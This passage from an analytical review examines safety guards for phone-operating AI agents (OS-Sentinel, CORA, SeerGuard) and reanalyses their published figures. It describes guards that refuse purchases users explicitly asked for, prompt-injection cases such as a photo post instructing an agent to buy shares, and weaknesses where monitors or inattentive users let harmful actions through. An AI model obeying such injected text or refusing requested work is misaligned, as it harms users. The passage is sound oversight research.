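| gpt-oss-120b | 56 | 80 | 41 | 63 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54 | 83 | 41 | 68 |
| GPT-4o mini | 25 | 69 | 9 | 45 |
| GPT-4o | 51 | 78 | 29 | 56 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 80 | 39 | 57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 54 | about 78 | about 33 | about 34 |

With GPT-4o, the verifier caught 27 more unsafe runs but also raised 27 more false alarms, so accuracy stayed the same. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the combined system flagged two thirds of the safe runs. Sun and colleagues describe the results with this model as strong and point out that a compressed version could run on the phone.

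These counts also allow a fairer test of the verifier. Among the runs that the judge had passed, a random alarm would flag the same share of safe and unsafe runs. With the first five judges, the verifier flagged between 52% and 60% of the unsafe runs that the judge had missed, and between 29% and 44% of the safe runs that it had correctly passed. The verifier therefore seems to add some information. The evidence is thin, though, because the gap with GPT-4o is 16 percentage points with a 95% margin of about 18 points either way, and the other judges assessed the same runs, so their results are not independent evidence.

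With the verifier added, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 24 more unsafe runs and raised only about one more false alarm. This is the paper's best result and the one that most needs repeating. Claude's accuracy of 71.7% would be 146.3 of the 204 runs, while the accuracies for the other five models all correspond to whole numbers of runs. Claude's figures may be averages over several attempts or come from a slightly different set of runs.

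### Requiring both parts to agree

The comparison of strict and consensus modes gives another reason for caution. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, Sun and colleagues report:

| Mode | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 73.2% | 70.2 |
| Consensus | 66.5% | 52.8 |

The F1 of 70.2 matches the main result in sampled mode, but the accuracy there is 69.1%, not 73.2%.

Sun and colleagues interpret the fall in F1 as confirming that the two parts complement each other, because the parts seldom flag the same runs. But requiring both parts to agree usually lowers F1 by a lot. In the invented example with independent detectors, F1 fell from 74.1 to 44.8, a larger drop than Sun and colleagues observed.

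Consensus mode looks more useful than its F1 score suggests. Its scores imply that it caught about 38 of the 102 unsafe runs and flagged only about 5 safe ones. A developer could let consensus mode block actions and use strict mode only to ask the user a question.

The two modes can also be checked against each other. For any two detectors, the number of runs that at least one flags plus the number that both flag equals the sum of their separate counts. For the Claude figures, this implies that the verifier alone caught about 54 to 62 unsafe runs, depending on the mode, with only four or five false alarms. Its accuracy would then be 74% to 78%, higher than the combined system's.

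The GPT-4o mini results contradict this. That judge flagged 9 safe runs on its own and the combined system flagged 45, so the verifier must have flagged at least 36. Its rules don't depend on the judge model, so its false alarms should be the same in both experiments. Either the verifier changed between the experiments, or some of the published figures are wrong, or the judge gave different answers when Sun and colleagues ran it again. They could resolve this by publishing each part's verdict on each run.

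### Finding the unsafe step

The step-level detection results are harder to interpret. A correctly passed safe run scores 1, and a false alarm or a missed unsafe run scores 0. A flagged unsafe run scores between 0 and 1 by the formula for step-level detection, with B set to 3, so an alarm three or more steps off scores 0. Sun and colleagues average the scores over all runs and multiply by 100.

By this formula, a detector that never raised an alarm would score 50, because half of the runs are safe. The reported scores range from 12.5 to 31.4, so every detector would be worse than having none.

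The average more likely covers only the unsafe runs, where a model that flagged nothing would score 0. GPT-4o mini has the lowest score, 12.5. If that were an average over all 204 runs, the model could have passed at most 25 of the 102 safe ones, yet it passed 93 in consecutive mode. However, the paper states that the average covers all instances, so it is unclear which runs were used. If the safe runs were left out, the scores do not penalise false alarms on them.

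The verifier helped less here than with whole runs. The score rose from 24.6 to 31.4 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 12.5 to 20.6 with GPT-4o mini, but by less than half a point with gpt-oss-120b and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. With GPT-4o it fell from 23.5 to 23.3, although the paper claims an improvement over all baselines. One reason may be that strict mode can only move the first alarm earlier. If the judge correctly flags step 6 but the verifier finds an email address at step 2, the run's score drops from 1 to 0.

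### Clearing a cache and dismissing notifications

Sun and colleagues examined cases where OS-Sentinel and the human annotators disagreed. Some false alarms came from the file check, as with the user who asked an agent to clear an app's cache. The researchers attribute a significant portion of the false alarms to errors like this.

A whitelist could remove that particular error, but an app's cache is only one of many things a user might reasonably want changed. A more general fix would compare the change with the user's request. A hash alone isn't enough for this comparison, because the verifier would need both the instruction and a record of which file had changed.

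The judge made a different mistake when an agent dismissed a batch of notifications and removed a few too many. Annotators often accepted this if the extra notifications were only promotions, but the judge tended to flag any bulk deletion that the user had not confirmed. The judge is arguably more careful here, since a person reviewing the run afterwards knows that nothing important was lost. A guard would have to decide before the notifications disappeared, when one of them might be important, such as a message from the bank.

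### The case for catching more

Sun and colleagues defend strict mode on the grounds that a false alarm only pauses the agent while the user checks, whereas a missed harm can mean lost data or a privacy breach that nobody can reverse. They propose that the detector approve ordinary actions automatically and ask the user only about the rest.

This is a good argument for accepting some false alarms, but their number matters. With GPT-4o, strict mode raised the share of unsafe runs caught and the share of safe runs wrongly flagged by the same amount. If one run in a thousand were unsafe on real phones, each additional catch would come with 999 additional false alarms. At ten seconds per question, the user would spend nearly three hours answering needless questions for each additional harm the verifier helped prevent. That may be worthwhile if the harm is an emptied bank account, but not if it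 is an embarrassing sticker.

The burden would probably be lighter on routine tasks, but the proposal saves the user's attention only if the detector approves most safe runs without user input. In consecutive mode, it approved between a third and two thirds of safe runs, depending on the judge.

Sun and colleagues also report that the combined system had an accuracy above 80% on the unsafe runs alone. This is the same as recall, so it leaves out false alarms. It is also higher than the recall in the main results, which for the three models in that analysis was 68% to 78% in consecutive mode and lower in sampled mode.

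### Access to system data

The file check works only if the detector can read the system state trace. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the method harder to use on closed systems such as Apple's iOS. They argue that on Android an ordinary background service could collect the data with permissions the user grants, without administrator access.

That seems optimistic for the file check. Android's Storage Access Framework, one of the interfaces they name, lets a user give an app access to chosen documents and folders, but it would not normally reach protected system files such as the settings file in their example. A phone maker could build the check into the operating system, but an independent developer might have to rely mainly on the text checks.

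They also report an average delay of 66 milliseconds per detection for models accessed over the internet. This is surprisingly short for sending screenshots and waiting for a written answer, so the figure may not cover the whole process.

### How far the two parts complement each other

Sun and colleagues also compare detectors across the ten risk categories, using only the unsafe runs and with GPT-4o as the judge. They report that OS-Sentinel detects harm more evenly than either the rule baseline or the judge alone, each of which does well in some categories and badly in others.

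Much of this result follows from strict mode, because adding a second detector can never lower the number of unsafe runs flagged in any category, as long as the judge's answers stay the same. Even a random alarm would help most in the categories where the judge had missed the most unsafe runs. With GPT-4o, the combined system flagged 76% of the unsafe runs but also 55% of the safe ones, and the comparison by category does not count those false alarms.

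Better evidence comes from which checks responded to which harms. The file check was especially sensitive to destructive operations. The keyword and pattern checks triggered more often on security evasion, harmful content and legal or compliance violations. This is roughly the split one would hope for, though the paper doesn't give the rates.

The table shows where the checks would be expected to help, based on their design, in earlier examples and in two cases from the paper. Its entries are not test results.

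| Situation | File check | Text checks | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system file changes while the agent accepts meeting invitations | Catches it | Miss it | Misses it |
| The agent sends someone bank account details | Misses it | Probably catch it | Catches it |
| A shared schedule shows a visit to a psychiatry clinic | Misses it | Probably miss it | May catch it |
| A shared schedule shows "St Mary's, room 4, 3 pm" | Misses it | Miss it | Probably misses it |
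| The door code goes to the wrong Alex | Misses it | Cannot tell the two apart | Cannot tell the two apart |

The system-level checks and the judge complement each other most clearly in the first row, where the change appears only in the system data. In the second row, the text checks and the judge largely duplicate each other, since both react to sensitive information on the screen. The last two rows contain nothing that looks dangerous, so adding more detectors of the same kinds wouldn't help.

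## Executing only the actions below a calibrated risk level

OS-Sentinel's thresholds are preset, and a developer learns the resulting error rates only by testing. A developer can instead decide how much harm is tolerable and then calculate a threshold from labelled examples. A model scores the risk of each action the agent proposes, and the phone carries out the action only if the score is below the threshold. Otherwise the agent reconsiders, asks the user or stops. Researchers call this selective execution, and CORA applies it to phones.

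### One action in CORA

Feng and colleagues give the example of a user who wants the cheapest daytime flight from Paris to Malmö. During the search, a pop-up claims that the user's account is in danger and offers a link. CORA handles the agent's next action as follows:

1. It keeps the user's request fixed from the start, a mechanism called Goal-Lock. The models receive the pop-up's text separately, marked as untrusted evidence.
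2. The agent proposes an action, such as tapping the link.
3. A model called the Guardian takes in the request, the screen, the recent history and the proposed action, and returns a risk score s between 0 and 1.
4. If s is at or below a threshold τ, the phone carries out the action.
5. If s is above τ, a second model, the Diagnostician, writes an explanation, names the type of harm and chooses a response. The intended response is to stop for misuse, to ask the user for injection, and to have the agent reconsider for misbehaviour.

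The Guardian's scores are probably far too high for ordinary phone use, because about half of its 1,588 training examples were harmful and the training gave those examples three times the weight of safe ones. A score of 0.9 therefore does not mean a 90% chance of harm. The calibration corrects for the inflated scores because it uses only their order.

In the paper's tests with τ at 0.7, Goal-Lock reduced the share of proposed actions that were both harmful and executed from 5.6% to 1.3%. But Goal-Lock works through the wording and layout of the models' input, so a persuasive pop-up could still affect the score.

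### Choosing the threshold

CORA sets τ by conformal risk control, a general method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, developed for machine-learning models. The developer needs a budget α and a calibration set of n labelled actions that the Guardian did not train on. Let K(τ) be the number of harmful actions in that set with scores at or below τ. The threshold is then the largest τ for which

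(K(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

Feng and colleagues report tests with 1,075 actions and a budget of 5%. K(τ) + 1 can therefore be at most 0.05 × 1,076 = 53.8, so at most 52 harmful actions may fall below the threshold. The developer sorts the actions by score, then raises the threshold and stops just before the 53rd harmful one.

The added 1 stands for the next action on a real phone, which the formula assumes to be harmful and executed. This sets a minimum size for the calibration set, because 1/(n + 1) alone must not exceed the budget:

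| Budget | Harmful actions allowed below the threshold, with 1,075 examples | Fewest examples that can meet the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52 | 19 |
| 1% | 9 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 999 |
| 0.01% | Budget cannot be met | 9,999 |

If the set is too small for the budget, the guard has to hold back every action.

To prove that the limit holds, suppose the developer also had the score and label of the next action. They could then choose the largest threshold τ′ at which no more than a share α of all n + 1 actions are harmful and executed. If the actions are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the next action is as likely as any other to be one of the harmful, executed ones, so the chance of this is at most α. The real formula counts the next action as harmful and executed, so its threshold is never higher than τ′. Lowering the threshold never increases the number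 of harmful actions executed, so the limit also holds for the real threshold.

The last step works only if lowering the threshold can never increase the harm. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this property the risk can exceed the budget by almost any amount.

### What the budget limits

The method guarantees that the next proposed action has at most a probability α of being both harmful and executed automatically. This probability is an average over possible calibration sets and next actions.

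This method limits executed harmful actions as a share of all proposed actions, including those the guard holds back. Feng and colleagues write that a budget of 1% keeps harmful actions to 1% of autonomous actions, but their formula does not ensure this. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions and the guard executes 200, of which 40 are harmful. Those 40 are 4% of the proposed actions, which is within a 5% budget, but 20% of the executed actions.

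*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) distinguishes these two rates and offers a method for controlling each. The rate per executed action is harder to control because a stricter threshold can raise it. If the guard in the example became stricter and held back another 100 actions, all of them safe, 40% of the executed actions would be harmful. In Feng and colleagues' tests, the two rates are close because the Guardian executed 967 of the 1,075 proposed actions. Of those 967, 26 were harmful, which is 2.4% of the proposed actions and 2.7% of the executed ones.

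A budget is also meaningless without the base rate of harm. If one proposed action in a thousand is harmful on real phones, an agent with no guard already meets a budget of 1%. Halving the harm would require a budget of 0.05% and at least 1,999 labelled actions. About two of those 1,999 would be harmful, and the threshold would have to be below the score of every harmful action.

The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, so a developer who calibrates once can still exceed the risk budget. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their method on finding tumour tissue in medical images, with a budget of 10% for missed tissue. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average miss rate was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were roughly normally distributed, the miss rate exceeded 10% in nearly half of the splits, although part of that spread comes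 from the limited number of test images. Because the guarantee covers only the average, a budget of 0.1% can need only 999 examples, while the rule of three requires about 3,000 clean runs to show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.1%.

The budget applies to each action, but a task takes many actions. With a budget of 1% per action, a run of ten actions can have up to a 10% chance of including a harmful one, or 9.6% if the actions are independent. A budget of 5% per action raises the chance for independent actions to 40%. To keep the risk for the whole run at 1%, the developer would need a budget of about 0.1% per action, which requires at least 999 examples.

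The developer could instead treat each run as one example and count it as harmful if the guard executes any harmful action in it. A risk limit of 1% per run would then need only 99 runs. But a recording doesn't show what the agent would have done after the guard held back an action.

### Phones that differ from the calibration set

Exchangeability is a strong assumption for actions on a phone. Actions from the same run resemble one another, so 1,075 actions carry less information than 1,075 separate cases. If each run had seven actions, the 1,075 would come from only about 150 runs. Feng and colleagues put all of a run's actions in the same part of the data, so near-copies from one run don't appear in both calibration and testing, but they still count each action separately.

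The mix of apps also varies between users. To correct for this, CORA can give each calibration action a weight

w = (the app's share of actions in use) / (its share in the calibration set),

within fixed limits. If a banking app accounts for 10% of the calibration actions but 30% of someone's actual use, each of its actions gets a weight of 3.

This corrects for a change in how often people use each app, if actions within an app are as risky as before and the Guardian scores them just as well. It can't help with an app that is missing from the calibration set, because there are no examples to give more weight to. It also can't correct for a redesigned payment screen, a new model behind the agent or a new kind of fraud. Feng and colleagues call the method a conservative extension and don't claim that it restores the original guarantee.

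Weighting also makes small budgets harder to meet. In the weighted formula, the largest possible weight replaces the added 1. If that weight is 10 and the average is 1, the smallest budget achievable with 1,075 examples rises from about 0.09% to about 0.9%.

Even with the right weights, average risk can stay within its limit while one app remains dangerous. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) warns that a threshold chosen for a whole population can let the risk in a minority group far exceed the budget. If 2% of a user's actions took place in a banking app and all of them were harmful, the agent could execute them all and still meet a budget of 5%. A developer could calibrate a separate threshold for each app, but each app would then need its own examples, at least 999 for a budget of 0.1%.

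### How CORA performed

CORA's base agent is AutoGLM, an open model for operating phones. The table compares the two on the harmful half of Phone-Harm (called Harm-150) and on MobileRisk:

| | AutoGLM alone | With CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Harm-150: harm rate | 3.58% | 4.37% |
| Harm-150: "goal achievement" | 44.4% | 79.8% |
| MobileRisk: recall | 44.1% | 76.5% |
| MobileRisk: false-alarm rate | 26.5% | 53.9% |

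The harm rate, which the budget limits, is higher with the guard than without it. Holding actions back cannot raise this rate on the same set of proposed actions, so the two rows probably cover different sets. The percentages support this, since AutoGLM's harm rate, like those of four other systems in the comparison, corresponds to a whole number of harmful actions out of 279, while CORA's does not. Even without the guard, the agent was within a 5% budget.

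CORA's 4.37% is also within the 5% limit, but the guarantee did not ensure this because the Phone-Harm tasks are not exchangeable with the calibration data. Feng and colleagues wrote the tasks independently of that data, which made the benchmark a harder and more informative test.

The paper's main text describes "goal achievement" as whether the intervention on a task was correct, but an appendix defines it as the share of steps executed. By the appendix's definition, an agent without a guard should score 100%, not 44.4%. The figures fit counts of 79 out of 99 for CORA and 44 out of 99 for AutoGLM. A total of 99 looks more like a number of tasks than of steps, though Harm-150 has 150 tasks. Because it is unclear what was measured, the rise from 44.4% to 79.8% is weak evidence that CORA helps users get what they want.

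A more serious problem is that adding the Diagnostician put the system over its budget. In tests on 1,075 held-out actions, 2.4% of the proposed actions were harmful and executed with the Guardian alone, compared with 5.7% when the Diagnostician was added at the same threshold. The calibration covers only the Guardian's decisions, but the Diagnostician can release actions that the Guardian held back. Converted to counts, the percentages imply that the Diagnostician released 36 actions, of which 35 were harmful. This is so odd that the two experiments may have counted executed actions differently. The natural remedy would be to calibrate the whole system, counting every harmful action it executes.

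The comparison with AutoGLM on MobileRisk is sound because both systems' results are consistent with the full set of 204 runs, half of them unsafe. CORA caught 78 of the 102 unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 55 of the 102 safe ones, while AutoGLM alone caught 45 and wrongly flagged 27. CORA's results are almost exactly the same as those of OS-Sentinel with GPT-4o as its judge. CORA's F1 score of 66.4 is just below the 66.7 that a detector would get by flagging every run.

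The percentages for AutoGLM with a second model as critic, like those for GPT-5, seem to come from a different sample than CORA's, so the results can't be compared. They are arithmetically consistent with 130 runs, only 7 of them unsafe. The critic's 86.9% accuracy therefore doesn't show that it beats CORA, which scored 61.3% on a balanced set.

CORA interrupted ordinary work much less often than the MobileRisk result suggests. On Phone-Harm's harmless tasks, it called the Diagnostician on only 0.42% of steps. If these calls were independent, a harmless run of 20 steps would have about an 8% chance of at least one. The MobileRisk figure of 53.9% is higher partly because half of that benchmark's safe runs are corrected copies of unsafe ones. On 20 harmless tasks from AndroidWorld, the agent completed 8 with CORA and 6 without it. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it shows no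 large loss from using CORA.

### Predicting what an action will do

The Guardian gives a score without describing what is likely to happen. *SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) makes the prediction explicit. It first checks the user's instruction and refuses plainly malicious requests. For each action the agent then proposes, a world model (a model that predicts how a situation will change) describes the next screen in words and labels the action safe or unsafe. An unsafe label ends the run.

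In one test, a post in a photo app contained an instruction to buy 100 Nvidia shares, and the agent tried to open a stock-trading app. SeerGuard predicted a possible financial loss and blocked the action. The same system allowed it when run with an untrained version of the underlying model, Qwen3-VL-8B.

Most dangers in MobileSafetyBench become apparent only during the task. Yu and colleagues examined its 150 high-risk tasks and found only 14 with a risk visible in the instruction itself. The first stage caught 10 of these, so the world model has to detect most of the dangers.

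They tested SeerGuard with three agents on that benchmark and report two combined scores. One of them is the risk-cost score,

α × (share of high-risk tasks completed) + (1 − α) × (share of low-risk tasks refused),

where α here is the weight given to harm. With a weight of 0.8, the score fell from 0.347 to 0.135 for the agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B. Since the paper gives the scores for several weights, one can solve for the underlying rates:

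| Agent | High-risk tasks completed | High-risk tasks refused | Low-risk tasks completed | Low-risk tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 37% | 49% | 92% | 1% |
| GPT-5.1 with SeerGuard | 13% | 69% | 65% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% | 49% | 93% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with SeerGuard | 16% | 79% | 69% | 26% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43% | 13% | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with SeerGuard | 13% | 66% | 34% | 17% |

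SeerGuard prevented about two thirds of the harmful completions with every agent. The two stronger agents also completed about a quarter fewer low-risk tasks, although Yu and colleagues describe the loss of usability as minimal. Much of this loss comes from ending the run at the first alarm instead of asking the user.

Some of the refusals probably come from the training data. In one example from the paper, the user asks the agent to buy a white T-shirt on Amazon, and tapping the checkout button is labelled "unsafe" because it leads to a payment. In another, a user wants to link a new credit card to PayPal, and typing the card number is labelled unsafe. A model that learns from such examples will tend to refuse purchases the user has asked for.

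On MobileRisk, SeerGuard's world model had a recall of 79.4% and an accuracy of 69.6%, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 40%. Its rates of misses and false alarms were both lower than CORA's. An appendix gives an accuracy of 67.6% for what seems to be the same model, so the lead over CORA is real but its exact size is uncertain.

The predictions are fairly unreliable. The model answered 76.2% of yes-or-no questions about the next screen correctly, compared with 83.2% for people and 70.2% for the same model without the special training. The test used familiar kinds of screen, since about a third of the 148,000 training examples were questions from the same source. Yu and colleagues report no separate test on unfamiliar apps or layouts, where accuracy is likely to be lower.

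The model is instructed to predict the result from standard conventions for phone interfaces, so its prediction could be wrong for an app that breaks those conventions. In most apps, for example, tapping a photo opens it. If an unfamiliar app posted the photo immediately, the model would probably predict a larger view and label the tap safe. The paper lists missed fine-grained risks and false alarms on harmless tasks as remaining problems.

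Prediction also adds little delay. The check takes about 1.7 seconds per action, and the average run with the Qwen agent fell from 3.49 to 3.35 minutes because refused runs end early. SeerGuard has no adjustable risk level, but a developer could have the world model return a score instead of a label and calibrate that score as in CORA.

### How often users can usefully confirm

CORA passes some of its uncertain cases to the user, which helps only if the user notices the dangerous ones. The most direct evidence on whether users do comes from coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. This rate alone is weak evidence that they miss dangerous requests, since most requests are presumably safe.

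The company therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to support making the automatic check its default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Commands are also harder to read than a question such as "Pay 900 euros to a new payee?" The rate on phones could well be higher. But *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites earlier research in which few users paid attention to the permission screens shown when they installed an app. It also cites a study of people supervising agents that operate a screen.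 Supervision helped them avoid manipulative interfaces but narrowed their attention and added to their mental load.

Inattentive users could push CORA over its risk budget. In one experiment, Feng and colleagues replaced the Diagnostician with simple rules, and 95 harmful actions went ahead, so at least that many of the 1,075 proposed actions were harmful. The Guardian had executed 26 of them and held back the other 69, which the rules then let through. If users had to confirm each of those 69 and refused 13.6%, the Anthropic figure, about 60 would go ahead. With the 26 already executed, harmful actions would make up 8% of all proposed actions, against a budget of 5%.

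The number of questions depends on the tasks. At the rate on Phone-Harm's harmless tasks, someone who gives the agent three ten-step tasks a day would get at most about one question every eight days. At the false-alarm rate on MobileRisk, they would get up to 1.6 needless questions a day. Both are far fewer than a coding agent can ask in an afternoon. Anthropic measured the decline in attention within a single session, so it is unclear whether a few questions a week would have the same effect.

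The content of the question also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of coding agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command without explaining its effect (some cases involved both). A phone agent that asks "Share calendar?" also fails to explain the effect. If the question lists the entries and the recipients, the user can spot the clinic visit.

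People seem to engage more with questions that are less frequent and more meaningful. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual requests. Many of those rejections are probably about preferences rather than safety, but they show that users read the plans. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests showing whether an action is reversible and reserving stronger warnings for irreversible ones. A phone agent would then ask before making a payment, but not before adding a calendar entry that the user can delete.

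The same study warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than preference. This matters for calibration because a developer might label every approved action as safe. If users refused only 13.6% of harmful actions, a threshold that let through 9 actions labelled harmful would let through about 66 that were actually harmful. With 1,075 examples, a risk budget set at 1% would then allow about 6%.
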